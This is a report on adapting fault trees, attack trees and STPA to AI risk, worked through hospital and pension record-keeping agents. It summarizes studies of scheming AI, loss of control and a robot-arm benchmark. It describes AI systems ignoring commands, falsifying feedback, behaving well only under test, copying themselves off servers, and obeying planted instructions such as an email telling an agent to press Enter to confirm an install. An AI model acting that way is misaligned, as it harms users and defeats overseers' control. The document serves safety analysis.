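An event tree runs forward. The analyst starts with one event that sets things in motion and splits the diagram at each safeguard, according to whether it works. In the hospital, with the original invented figures, the starting event is a harmful deletion request, with a probability of 0.08 a year. There are three outcomes:

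- the approver stops the request (0.072 a year);
- the approver lets it through, but the backups restore the records (0.0076 a year);
- the approver lets it through and the backups fail (0.0004 a year).

The fault tree leaves out the middle outcome because the records are restored. But that outcome is 19 times as likely as permanent loss, and a hospital without records for a day could give someone the wrong drug. An analyst who notices this might add a second end state to the list.

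Probabilistic risk assessment uses both kinds of diagram. *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* (Wright, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order of work for a nuclear plant. Analysts list possible initiating events, such as a pipe rupture, and build fault trees for undesired events, such as a failure to shut down the reactor. They then draw event trees to follow the most important initiating events through the plant's safety responses to different outcomes.

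An attack tree looks much like a fault tree, but the top event is an attacker's goal. The branches below it show the steps the attacker must complete and the alternatives for each step. In a fault tree, each branch under an OR gate adds to the probability of the event above it, because any of the branches might happen. An attacker can choose a branch, and will often prefer the cheapest or the one defenders are least likely to notice. Analysts therefore often label the branches with costs or required skills instead of probabilities.

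Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker could hide an instruction to the agent in a referral letter for $500 or bribe a clerk for $20,000. If the hospital vets its clerks more carefully and the price of a bribe doubles, an attacker who was going to send a letter is unaffected. A fault tree that gave each route its own yearly probability would still show the vetting as an improvement.

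Wright and colleagues criticize conventional risk assessment for treating safeguards as static, when an intelligent adversary can bypass or manipulate them. They also note that analysts often discard scenarios that need several independent events because the combined probability is so low. But an attacker can make those events happen together, and so can a scheming model that plans its way around safeguards. Attack trees may therefore suit some kinds of misalignment as well as misuse and compromise, but like CCE, they are poorly suited to mistakes.

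### Tracing AI risks in both directions

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) applies these methods to general-purpose AI. In its framework, a pathway leads from a feature of the AI system, through intermediate steps, to harm to people, society or the natural world. The feature may be a capability, an area of knowledge or an affordance such as internet access. Assessors trace pathways in both directions.

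Event trees help trace forward from a capability to the harm it could cause. In the forward example, a system uses advanced reasoning to exploit a security flaw, which disrupts critical infrastructure and harms society. Fault trees help trace backward from a harm to the capabilities it would require. The backward example starts with mass manipulation of a society. That would require advanced psychological modeling, which in turn requires sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behavior.

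Wisakanto and colleagues argue that forward and backward tracing complement each other. Forward tracing explores what a system's features might lead to, while backward tracing keeps the analysis tied to concrete harms and helps assessors judge whether the forward analysis is complete. In one of their pathways, an attacker plants a document in the collection that an AI system consults, the system later retrieves it, and hidden instructions make the system send sensitive data to an outsider. An assessor working backward from the data breach could arrive at the same document, but also at an employee who attached the wrong file to an email.

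The manipulation example ends at the system's own abilities. The hospital tree also includes an inattentive approver and a bad backup, which are not part of the agent. An analyst who stops tracing at the AI system will tend to recommend changes to that system, even where a change elsewhere would be cheaper. The framework does allow for conditions outside the AI system, and its examples of intermediate steps include a laboratory that makes a DNA sequence to an AI system's specifications without a safety review.

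Wisakanto and colleagues also depart from how engineers use fault trees. Because failure statistics are lacking, they ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. They favor covering many pathways over studying a few in depth. They have assessors look for harm from an AI system's incompetence as well as its competence, which covers mistakes that a search for dangerous abilities could miss.

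### Two sets of AI pathways

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) builds pathways forward for six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offense, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. For each risk, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of one scenario.

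In the biological scenario, the hazard is an AI tool for designing biological agents. A malicious actor uses it to design, produce and release one, and people die. The flowchart helps to place safeguards at both ends of this sequence. Developers can limit the tool's abilities, and public health agencies can make a pandemic less likely or less severe. But Chin classifies this risk as intentional. A researcher using the same tool could cause the same deaths by accidentally releasing an agent, and an analyst who started from the deaths would have to consider that route.

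Starting from the hazard also leaves the end state poorly defined. For cyber offense, Chin lists compromised infrastructure, supply-chain disruption and international conflict as consequences, and ends the list with "etc." The geopolitical pathway is even less specific, because almost any event could set off a war once tensions are high enough. Chin acknowledges that each flowchart shows only one scenario and that none includes probabilities. The flowcharts illustrate how a harm could unfold, so they can't be used to estimate how many pathways a forward analysis would find.

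*A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* starts with a largely settled outcome, in which humans lose control over an AI system and its impacts after a company uses AI to automate its own research. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, released the map in June 2026 to describe ways this could happen. The worry is that a misaligned system could pass its misalignment on to the systems it helps to build.

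Apollo Research does not say whether it built the map forward or backward, and it drew on existing threat scenarios as well as its own expertise. The map has a fixed end state, as a fault tree does, but it also has a fixed starting point. It assumes that a highly capable AI system working on AI research is misaligned and inclined to scheme, and it includes only pathways that the system carries out itself.

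Applied to the hospital, the same assumptions would set the probability of misalignment to 1 and delete the branches for misuse and compromise. That suits Apollo Research's purpose, because a scheming system hides its intentions and a developer could deploy one unknowingly. Assuming misalignment moves attention to the safeguards, much as CCE does by assuming that the attacker is already inside. But an AI company that wanted to cover every route to loss of control would also need to consider, for example, what happens if an outsider steals or corrupts the research system.

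### Missing branches

The hospital tree is incomplete because it has branches for misalignment, misuse and compromise but none for mistakes, such as an agent confusing two patients with the same name. If we assume, for illustration, that mistakes have a probability of 0.1 a year, the total rises from 0.0004 to 0.0009. The original tree would then account for only 44 percent of the risk, and checking its arithmetic would not reveal the missing branch.

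Vesely and colleagues acknowledge that a fault tree covers only the faults the analyst considers most credible. They call calculated probabilities such as 10⁻¹⁶ absurd, because such a system will fail far more often in some way nobody considered. Extra safeguards can make this problem worse. If the hospital added a second, independent backup with the same failure rate, the calculated risk would fall from 0.0004 to 0.00002. But if ransomware that never touches the agent had a 0.0001 yearly chance of destroying every copy, that unlisted route would be five times as likely as all the listed ones together.

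A panel under the physicist Hal Lewis found gaps of this sort in the Reactor Safety Study. It concluded in 1978 that the study had not properly considered earthquakes, fires and human error, and had looked only at reactors running at full power. Robert Budnitz, a member of the panel, said in a 2015 lecture that Bartel reports that, in hindsight, the study had missed no important accident sequence and its frequencies were "more or less right". His view of the frequencies seems generous, since cores have melted more often than the study predicted. If he is right about the sequences, the study had high coverage, measured by pathways listed, and still underestimated the risk.

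### Accidents without a broken part

Some accidents happen even though every part works as intended. Suppose the hospital's agent merges two records that meet its written definition of a duplicate. The approver reads an accurate description of the merge and approves it under hospital policy. The backup system deletes old copies after 30 days, as designed. In the seventh week, a doctor looks for an allergy note that was in only one of the original records, and no copy remains.

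Chin connects such cases with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small problems interact in complex, tightly linked systems and cause catastrophe. A fault tree can include such a combination if somebody thinks of it. Vesely and colleagues warn that joining subsystems can produce failures that are not obvious from the separate parts. But an analyst who keeps asking which part failed is unlikely to identify the combination of a reasonable merging rule and a reasonable 30-day limit.

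Feedback loops are also hard to represent in a fault tree, because causes lie below their effects and an event cannot be among its own causes. The analyst has to cut the loop somewhere, and Stamatelatos and colleagues added guidance on doing so properly, but the cut can hide what matters most. If the hospital's agent makes good requests for months, the approver may begin to skim them. The hospital is pleased with the speed and sends the agent more work, which leaves the approver even less time for each request. The 0.1 in the calculation may therefore have been right at first but become badly wrong within months.

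Loops can also act very quickly. Chin describes the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, in which one large sell order, followed by selling from high-frequency trading algorithms, set off a sharp fall in US share prices. Almost $1 trillion in market value disappeared and prices rebounded in less than half an hour. Apollo Research worries about another loop, in which a misaligned system helps to train its successor, which may then help to train the next one. An analyst could draw a separate branch for each generation, but would have to decide in advance how many to draw.

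AI systems add a further problem because they can find routes that did not exist when the analyst drew the tree. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They also point out that an analyst can divide a power grid into generators and breakers with known failure rates, but cannot easily divide a neural network this way. A fault tree still works for the equipment and people around the model, such as the hospital's backups. For the interactions between them, analysts can use system-theoretic process analysis, which starts from the loops that a fault tree has to cut.

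## Working backward through the control structure

The hospital that merged two patient records lost an allergy note even though its AI agent, human approver and backups all worked as intended. Engineers use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for accidents like this. They draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive information in return, then ask how each command could contribute to a loss, which is STPA's term for an end state.

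### Why no part has to fail

Traditional hazard analysis divides a system into parts, estimates how often each part fails and combines the estimates. This works if each part behaves the same way alone as in the whole system and no feedback loops connect the parts. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that these assumptions suited older electromechanical machines but often do not hold for software and people. Many accidents now happen because parts interact badly, even though none of them has failed.

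One of their examples comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the ferries sailed, the cars on board moved with their engines off, so the devices worked as designed and disabled them. The ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to pull the cars ashore.

The Mars Polar Lander used engines to slow its descent, and its software had to shut them down as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this signal, but the software requirements did not mention it, so the software shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface. The lander hit the ground at about 50 miles an hour (Thomas, 2025, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*).

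Thomas adds that the safety assessment relied on failure-based methods, including fault trees, and overlooked the missing requirement. Thomas imagines an assessment in which a false touchdown requires three sensors to fail together, with a probability of one in a billion. An analyst who read that figure would probably move on.

An analyst who thought of the false signal could add it to a fault tree, so Leveson and Thomas overstate the case when they write that analysis by parts "cannot identify" such causes. But the lander's engineers were looking for failures, and they missed a sequence in which no part failed.

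The underlying confusion is between safety and reliability, according to a 2018 presentation for INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers. A hospital agent that crashes every afternoon is unreliable but doesn't harm the records, whereas one that applies a bad merging rule correctly every time is reliable but dangerous.

### Losses, hazards and control loops

STPA has four steps. In the first, stakeholders decide which losses they cannot accept, and the analyst identifies the hazards that could lead to them. STPA defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case external conditions, which is narrower than the usual meaning in risk management. Leveson and Thomas separate hazards from losses because designers control only part of what happens. For example, the designers of a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material, but they cannot control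 which way the wind would carry it.

For the permanent loss of patient records, the hospital's analyst could write two hazards:

- The live database lacks patient information that the hospital still needs.
- The hospital has no usable backup of its current patient information.

The fault tree joined conditions much like these with an AND gate, so reliable backups made a bad deletion look tolerable. STPA treats each condition as a hazard on its own, because either could lead to a loss in the worst case. The missing information might go unnoticed until the old backups have expired, or a fire might destroy the live servers when the backups are unusable. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the live database must keep all patient information that the hospital still needs."

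In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure. A controller is a person or program that gives commands to whatever is below it and receives feedback. It has a way of making decisions, called a control algorithm, and a picture of what is happening below, called a process model. In people, these are roughly their procedures and their understanding of the situation. The hospital has four controllers:

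- The records manager sets the approver's rules and workload, and sees how many requests the approver has cleared.
- The approver accepts or rejects each deletion, and reads the agent's description of it.
- The agent merges and deletes records, and reads the database.
- The backup administrator decides how long to keep copies and when to test them, and sees whether each night's job finished.

The drawing already shows two weaknesses. Everything the approver knows about a deletion comes from the agent that the approver has to supervise. The fault tree reflected this dependence only after the analyst suspected it and changed a number. The manager receives information about speed but not about errors, so the manager can't tell when the approver starts to skim. Such gaps seem to be common. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* reports that teams new to STPA often find missing feedback.

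An arrow on the diagram means only that a controller can send a command. The recipient may not obey it, so the diagram works as well for a misaligned agent as for a distracted employee.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. The table gives one hospital example for each of the four standard ways this can happen.

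| How the command is unsafe | Hospital example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The approver accepts a deletion while the record holds information that appears nowhere else | Live information is missing |
| Withheld | The backup administrator does not order a test after an update changes the backup software | No usable backup |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent deletes an approved record after staff have added new notes to it | Live information is missing |
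| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The backup administrator stops keeping old copies after 30 days, while staff are still finding errors in merged records | No usable backup |

Each entry needs to state the context in which the command is dangerous, because engineers would leave out a command that was always dangerous. The context has to describe the real situation, not what the controller believes about it. The analyst keeps an entry even when a safeguard exists. The first row would stay even if the hospital had excellent backups, because the hospital still wouldn't want its approver to accept such a deletion.

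Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete. They are, but an analyst may still miss cases within them, as with Kaplan and Garrick's "pipe break".

### Where the control loop goes wrong

The fourth step explains how the hazard could come about. Thomas sorts these loss scenarios into four classes, according to where the trouble lies in the loop. For the approver's decision on a deletion, they could look like this:

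- **A bad decision on correct feedback.** The screen shows that the record contains a unique allergy note, but the approver accepts the deletion anyway because the manager expects 200 decisions an hour.
- **Bad feedback.** The record contains the note, but the agent's description leaves it out.
- **A command that is not carried out as given.** The approver rejects the deletion, but a software fault turns the rejection into an acceptance on its way to the agent.
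- **A process that responds wrongly.** The agent receives the rejection and deletes the record regardless.

For each class, the analyst looks for causes that involve a failure and causes that do not, usually by asking people who know the system. To cover security, Leveson and Thomas also ask whether an adversary could produce the same effect. The agent's description might omit the allergy because the agent summarizes carelessly, because it is misaligned and leaves out anything that might lead to a rejection, or because an attacker hid an instruction in a referral letter.

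Older versions of this step work backward from each unsafe control action to its causes. Thomas now recommends starting with these four broad scenarios and filling in the detail later, which he calls a top-down search rather than a backward one. STPA is still a consequence-first method, because the whole analysis starts from the losses. Thomas's order lets the team look for a remedy before it has listed every cause. On the Mars lander, a mechanical device that prevented engine shutdown before landing would have worked regardless of what caused the software error.

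### A deletion that was safe when the approver accepted it

The timing entry in the hospital's table leads to a pathway missing from the fault tree. At 9 a.m., the agent finds that a patient has two records, one of them empty, and asks to delete the empty one. At 10 a.m., the approver checks that the record is empty and accepts the request. The agent carries out all accepted deletions together at 6 p.m.

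At 3 p.m., a nurse opens the empty record, which has the right name on it, and enters a penicillin allergy. The agent deletes the record at 6 p.m., before the midnight backup, so no backup contains the allergy.

The fault tree required a harmful request, an approver who let it through and a backup that failed. Here the request was harmless when the agent made it, the approver was right to allow it, and the backup ran on schedule. An analyst could now add a branch for this sequence, but nothing in the tree would have suggested it. The STPA question about timing would, because it leads the analyst to consider what could change between the approval and the deletion. In Thomas's terms, the agent has bad feedback, because the record now contains an allergy and the agent is still relying on what it read at nine.

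A test of the agent's ability to find duplicates would not reveal the problem either, since the agent identified the duplicate correctly. The hospital could solve it by having the database refuse to delete any record that has changed since the deletion was approved. This would also stop an attacker who obtained approval to delete an empty record and then moved real notes into it.

The example is invented, so it illustrates how the question works but isn't evidence of how often asking it helps. Thomas, Kim, Harrington and Leveson used STPA to examine real health information technology at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, in a technical report listed among MIT's publications.

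### Google's pilot

Software services are a natural place to try a method that does not depend on finding a broken part. In a 2024 article for USENIX, a computing association, Falzone and Sloss explain that Google's engineers had usually approached reliability by tracing which services depended on which others, checking that each was reliable enough for the services that used it, and looking for patterns in past incidents.

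Falzone and Thomas (2021) described a pilot of STPA at the company, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. They concluded that the same analysis, done in advance, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

This is useful evidence that STPA can lead engineers to defects in a real system with modest effort, but weaker evidence that they would have found and fixed those defects in time. People who know about an incident can recognize its cause in a long list of scenarios. Before the incident, it would have been one item among many, and managers would have had to choose it for repair. We also can't calculate coverage from the four incidents without knowing the total, since four is 80 percent of five major incidents but only 10 percent of forty.

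The effect of hindsight is easier to see in a smaller example. A post on the blog Entropic Thoughts applied STPA to an Amazon Web Services outage and concluded that even an amateur outsider with limited public information could have found the underlying problems. But the blogger chose to analyze the system that manages internet names because it had caused the outage. Someone doing the analysis a month before the outage would first have had to pick that system out of all the others.

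Findings by analysts who do not already know what went wrong are more persuasive than a retrospective match. Leveson and Thomas mention comparisons in which the analysts had not heard about an accident, and only STPA found its cause. Thomas reports that analysts found catastrophic flaws in real aircraft controls after certification but just before operation, and flaws in online services about a week before they would have caused large outages. However, these reports come from people who develop and teach the method. Thomas also says that the newer scenario process has found something overlooked in every application so far, though a second look with another method might have done so too.

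Google, at least, is still interested in STPA. It says it is reexamining its beliefs about why incidents occur, and two of its employees helped teach a workshop in March 2026, for which *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) used software outages as the teaching material.

### Loss of control over an AI system

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ideas to study how people could lose control of systems that contain AI. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), the theory of accidents behind STPA, treats safety as keeping a system within set limits, so every accident involves a loss of control in this sense. Barrett and colleagues wanted to give analysts a table of AI-related causes to use as prompts in the last two steps of STPA.

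The paper describes several types of control system. People can control an AI model directly or control a larger system that contains one. They can act through an automated controller or get help from an AI assistant. Control loops can also be stacked, with regulators above companies, or run side by side and interfere with each other. Different loops operate while developers are designing, training and running a system. Hostile people or AI agents may try to subvert any of these loops.

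The detailed analysis covers only one type, in which people control a process that contains an AI system already in operation. It describes 16 loss scenarios.

| Part of the loop | Scenarios | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| How people decide | 5 | They depend on the AI too much to switch it off; they relax the rules after a quiet period; the AI acts faster than they can |
| What people believe about the AI | 6 | Its goals differ from those they intended; it behaves well only during tests; it is more or less capable than they think |
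| How the AI responds | 4 | It ignores commands that conflict with its own goals; it refuses a command because obeying would be dangerous |
| How commands and feedback travel | 1 | It manipulates the authentication check so that the real controller looks like an impostor |

More can go wrong in the last row than its single entry suggests, because Barrett and colleagues count falsified feedback under the AI's response.

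Some of these scenarios would be hard to find by starting from dangerous capabilities. If people overestimate an AI system and give it work it cannot do, the harm comes from too little ability, which capability thresholds are not designed to catch. If a company will not switch off a system because the system earns too much money, testing the model will not reveal the problem. A company that relaxes its rules after a year without accidents is in much the same position as the hospital approver who begins to skim.

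Barrett and colleagues try the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb threats. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody has identified. Human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the flags with intelligence from other sources. Their unsafe control actions include failing to withdraw an inadequate agent, withdrawing it too late, and putting it back into use too soon. Barrett and colleagues found the table straightforward to use, but they wrote both the table and the example.

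They call the table preliminary and did not compare it with one based on another method. They cite an earlier trial by Mylius (2025) as evidence that STPA can find causes in an AI system that less structured methods miss. They also leave out malicious people, and therefore most misuse and compromise, along with self-improving systems and collusion between AI agents.

Barrett and colleagues also exclude AI controllers, placing the AI only in the controlled process. The hospital's agent controls the database while the approver controls the agent. Their table does not cover the lower loop, between the agent and the database, where the late deletion happened.

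It is an open question whether the approach would work for an AI system far more intelligent than people. If such a system were uncontrollable, nobody could draw an effective control structure for it. Barrett and colleagues reply that trying could still be worthwhile, because it might show designers that they should not build the system.

### What the analysis costs

STPA mostly takes people's time, since it needs little more than pencil and paper. *STPA for program management* (2025) describes a small project on training materials about generative AI. Two facilitators and the program's owner each spent about an hour a week on it for four months, about 50 hours in total. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA has cost much less than traditional methods in comparisons. Thomas is more cautious about the newer way of building scenarios, which takes longer to teach and may or may not take longer to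 carry out.

A team also needs judgment, especially about how much detail to draw, which Google found hard to teach in a two-day course. An analyst who draws the hospital's "records staff" as one controller will not see that the manager's targets push the approver to hurry. Other errors matter less, such as labeling a command as feedback. According to Leveson and Thomas, an analyst who does this will usually reach the same scenarios anyway, because the last step examines missing and delayed feedback.

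The choice of system boundary has a larger effect. Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts that the designers have some control over. If the hospital's analyst included only the agent, the approver and the database, the analyst might never ask when nurses edit records. Even with a wide boundary, a control structure shows who commands and informs whom but usually not where things are. It would not show that the hospital keeps its backups in the same room as its live servers, where one fire could destroy both.

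The number of scenarios can also grow quickly. Each command can be unsafe in four ways, each of which has four classes of scenario, and each class can arise with or without a failure. For *n* commands, that gives

4 × 4 × 2 × *n* = 32*n*

questions. Ten commands produce 320 questions, before the analyst considers that one command may be dangerous in several contexts. Many of the answers will be "not applicable," and starting with broad scenarios helps, but somebody still has to review the rest.

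STPA does not use probabilities to shorten the list. Leveson and Thomas argue that people are bad at estimating rare events, and that engineers on real projects have dismissed plausible hazards as extremely unlikely. They suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to. A 2023 guide to STPA from VTT, a Finnish research center, includes a risk priority number among its optional extensions. Ranking by loss does not help the hospital, because every entry in its table leads to the same loss, so it would still have to decide whether to fix the late deletions or test the backups first.

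## One outcome, several causes: whether the source of harm can be left open

The hospital's AI agent might omit an allergy when describing a patient's record because of carelessness, misalignment or an attacker's hidden instruction. In all three cases, the omission would do no harm if the approver read the record instead of the agent's description. The hospital could therefore prevent the harm without finding out what caused the omission.

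Backward analysis relies a good deal on leaving the source of harm open. Its list of pathways can be short because one entry often covers several causes. Some researchers object that the analysis should start with the cause, because the cause determines which safeguards will work.

### The argument for leaving the cause open

The argument has three premises:

- Pathways with different causes often share their later steps.
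- People may have to act before they know the cause.
- A safeguard on the shared steps works whatever the cause.

The pension administrator's agent fits the claim about shared steps well. Whatever leads the agent to destroy the members' records, it has to send a delete command from an account with permission to delete, and the backups have to fail. But these steps are shared because there is only one database. If the end state is the release of a dangerous virus, a terrorist group and a careless laboratory may have no steps in common until people fall ill. In that case, the only shared steps left to work on are detecting and treating the disease.

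The need to act before knowing the cause is clearest in an emergency. Suppose an engineer sees that records are disappearing and traces the commands to the agent's account. Misuse, misalignment, compromise and mistake would each explain this equally well. The engineer should suspend the account and investigate afterward. A company choosing safeguards a year in advance has more time to think about causes, but it still can't know which one it will face.

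The claim that a safeguard works whatever the cause is the weakest of the three. All the causes pass through the step where the hospital's approver acts, but a compromised agent can mislead the approver, and in the earlier example this more than tripled the calculated risk. For the claim to hold, a safeguard must cover a step that all the causes share and work about equally well against each of them.

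### Ngo's proposal to drop the distinction

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed that people working on AI safety stop distinguishing misuse from misalignment. The two looked different when AI systems were only tools. Once the systems are agents, a person misusing one tells it to do something harmful on its own, and it then behaves much as it would if it had chosen the harmful goal itself.

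Ngo argues that the technical work overlaps too. Developers can use much the same tools to monitor an AI for misalignment as to monitor users for misuse. Detecting a model that behaves well until it switches to a different plan is like detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted in a model. Stopping one AI from sending another a message that makes it misbehave is like stopping a person from jailbreaking a model (persuading it to ignore its safety rules).

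These comparisons are convincing for detecting harm but less so for choosing a response. A developer who catches a malicious user can ban that user and leave the model in service. If the model itself is misaligned, banning a user does not solve the problem, because everyone else is using the same model.

On governance, Ngo thinks the size of the actor matters more than whether it is human. States have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, although people usually discuss these weapons as something terrorists might build with openly released AI, which is a reason not to release it. States will have advanced AI whether or not anyone releases it openly, so open release might mainly help those defending against them. Similarly, a misaligned system alone on one server is a very different threat from one that a major military uses widely.

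Ngo therefore suggests analyzing "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations would both count. Ngo says an analyst usually does not need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

This idea is consequence-first because it specifies an outcome and leaves open who causes it. But a backward analysis must also cover harms in which nobody is trying to grab power, such as when the pension office's agent confuses two databases or a resentful clerk orders it to wipe the records. Ngo presented the idea as a provocation and did not try it on a worked case.

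### DeepMind's division by adversary

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches highly skilled adults at most non-physical tasks. It divides the risks into four areas, mainly according to who the adversary is, if anyone. In misuse, the adversary is the user, while in misalignment it is the AI, which knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In mistakes, the AI causes harm without realizing it, so there is no adversary. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, and changing one person or system would not prevent them.

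Shah and colleagues group risks this way because each area needs different safeguards. A developer can limit a malicious user's access to dangerous abilities by vetting users, training the model to refuse harmful requests and protecting the model from theft. Vetting users doesn't help against a misaligned model, so the developer tries to train the model better, which requires people or other AI systems that can tell good behavior from bad even when the model is more capable than they are. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, releasing a system in stages and checking its actions automatically before they take effect.

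But their plan also contains safeguards that do not depend on the adversary. Monitoring and access restrictions appear under both misuse and misalignment. They propose treating the AI as an untrusted insider, so that it cannot do severe harm even if training fails to align it. They also say the areas overlap. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a malicious person to help it copy itself off the company's servers.

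The division also affects what gets studied. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the rest of their paper because they consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. They also leave out structural risks, because a developer acting alone can do little about them. An analyst working backward from an end state would have no reason to drop either category before seeing which pathways led there.

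### Trying both approaches on the pension agent

Suppose that cause *i* produces a harmful deletion with probability pᵢ in a given year, and that a safeguard fails to stop the loss with probability fᵢ when *i* is the cause. If the probabilities are small, the yearly risk is roughly

risk = Σ pᵢfᵢ.

The safeguard is cause-neutral if fᵢ has the same value, f, for every cause. The formula then becomes f × Σ pᵢ, and the administrator needs to know only how often harmful deletions happen in total.

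Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a harmful deletion from all causes is 0.1 a year. An offline backup that fails 5 percent of the time reduces the risk to 0.005, whatever the mix of causes. If the administrator instead screens the clerks who use the agent, this might prevent 90 percent of misuse and nothing else. Screening would then reduce the risk by 45 percent if half of the harmful deletions come from misuse, but by only 9 percent if a tenth do. The administrator therefore needs an estimate of how common misuse is to judge whether screening is worth the money.

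The table gives a rough judgment of how far six safeguards would protect the records against each cause.

| Safeguard | Misuse | Misalignment | Compromise | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline backup | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's account cannot delete live records | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| Screening the clerks | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alignment training | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
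| Removing hidden instructions from uploaded letters | No | No | Yes | No |
| Clear labels on the live and test databases | No | No | No | Yes |

The qualifier "mostly" is needed because an attacker or a misaligned agent could exploit a software flaw to get permissions it was not given. Even the offline backup's protection depends somewhat on the cause of harm. A patient saboteur could corrupt a few records each week until every stored copy contained the damage, while a confused agent would do this only by accident.

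The offline backup prevents one outcome, whatever the cause, but does nothing if the agent sends the members' bank details to a thief. Alignment training deals mainly with one cause but could help prevent theft, deletion and many other harms. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement. DeepMind sells its models to customers whose databases and backups it does not control, so it has good reason to organize its work by cause. A pension administrator has a few outcomes to prevent and cannot retrain the model, so working from the outcome suits it better.

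An analyst can combine the two approaches by leaving the cause open while tracing the pathways, then checking whether each proposed safeguard would fail more often for some causes than for others. If one would, the analyst needs a separate branch for each of those causes.

### Robot arms and three sources of risk

In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested one set of unsafe outcomes under different causes. They studied coding agents that control a robot arm. The agent looks at the scene through a camera, then writes and runs a program to move the arm. It can also read emails, web pages and files.

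The unsafe outcomes, U, include injury, damage to property, hazardous conditions such as a fire risk, prohibited images or text, and the compromise of the computer running the agent. If sₜ is the state of the scene and the computer at step t, a run τ is unsafe when

sₜ ∈ U for at least one t.

Nothing in this definition refers to the cause. Sun and Zhang then wrote 36 tasks with three sources of risk:

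- An unaware user asks for something that is normally harmless but dangerous in this scene, such as switching on a soldering iron that is lying on a wooden desk.
- A malicious user asks for something harmful, such as drawing a hateful symbol.
- A user makes a harmless request, but an outsider has planted instructions in an email, a software update or the output of the robot's own software.

In this report's terms, these are roughly mistake, misuse and compromise. The benchmark has no tasks in which the agent starts out misaligned.

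Three OpenAI models ran the tasks in simulation through Codex, the company's coding agent. One of them, GPT-6-Astra, ran at three levels of reasoning effort. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in an unsafe outcome.

| Model | Unaware user | Malicious user | Planted instructions | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra, low effort | 71 | 50 | 91 | 72 |
| GPT-6-Astra, medium effort | 76 | 63 | 82 | 75 |
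| GPT-6-Astra, high effort | 94 | 100 | 91 | 94 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 100 | 86 | 82 | 91 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 82 | 71 | 82 | 80 |

No model refused a task or asked for confirmation first, even when the user asked outright for something prohibited. The remaining runs were all attempts that failed for other reasons, such as clumsiness with the arm. The lower rates for malicious users therefore do not mean that the models were more careful with them. Drawing a symbol may simply be harder than wiping a circuit board with a wet cloth.

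The samples are also small. The percentages fit 17 tasks with an unaware user, 8 with a malicious user and 11 with planted instructions, with one malicious task missing in three of the five rows. Sun and Zhang emphasize that planted instructions succeeded consistently, at between 82 and 91 percent, but this range reflects a difference of one task, 9 versus 10 out of 11. For attacks that changed the robot's settings, they also counted a success as soon as the agent saved the change, whether or not the arm then moved. Adding up the five rows gives unsafe outcomes in about 85 percent of runs with an unaware user, 73 percent with a malicious user and 85 percent with planted instructions. Because the tasks differed between the groups, these figures do not show how much the cause itself matters. Measuring that would require running the same task with the same unsafe outcome under each cause.

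The study does show that a company could not have relied on these models' judgment to stop harm from any of the three sources. An assessment that tested only malicious requests would have missed most of the unsafe tasks. A few of the results also hold outside simulation. Sun and Zhang ran five tasks once each on a real robot arm with GPT-6-Astra, and the model completed all five, which included rubbing an exposed memory module with a wet tissue and pouring water over another.

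One task shows that a step may seem common to every pathway to harm when it isn't. Agent software often requires a person to confirm before it installs a program, which looks like a safeguard against every cause. In this task, an email asks the agent to press Enter while an installation window is open on the screen. The agent does so with the robot arm, and the computer treats the keystroke as the person's confirmation. Anyone who had assumed that every pathway required a person to confirm would have been wrong as soon as the agent got an arm.

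The results also support testing capabilities. GPT-6-Astra reached unsafe outcomes more often when it reasoned for longer, because it was better at completing what it started. Capability therefore affects how likely a pathway to harm is, even when it does not determine the cause.

### Limiting what the system can reach

Apollo Research's map of loss of control, described above, assumes a scheming AI. An earlier Apollo report, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), leaves the cause more open. It argues that researchers do not yet understand well enough which model capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control, so decision-makers should work on three things outside the model that they can already change.

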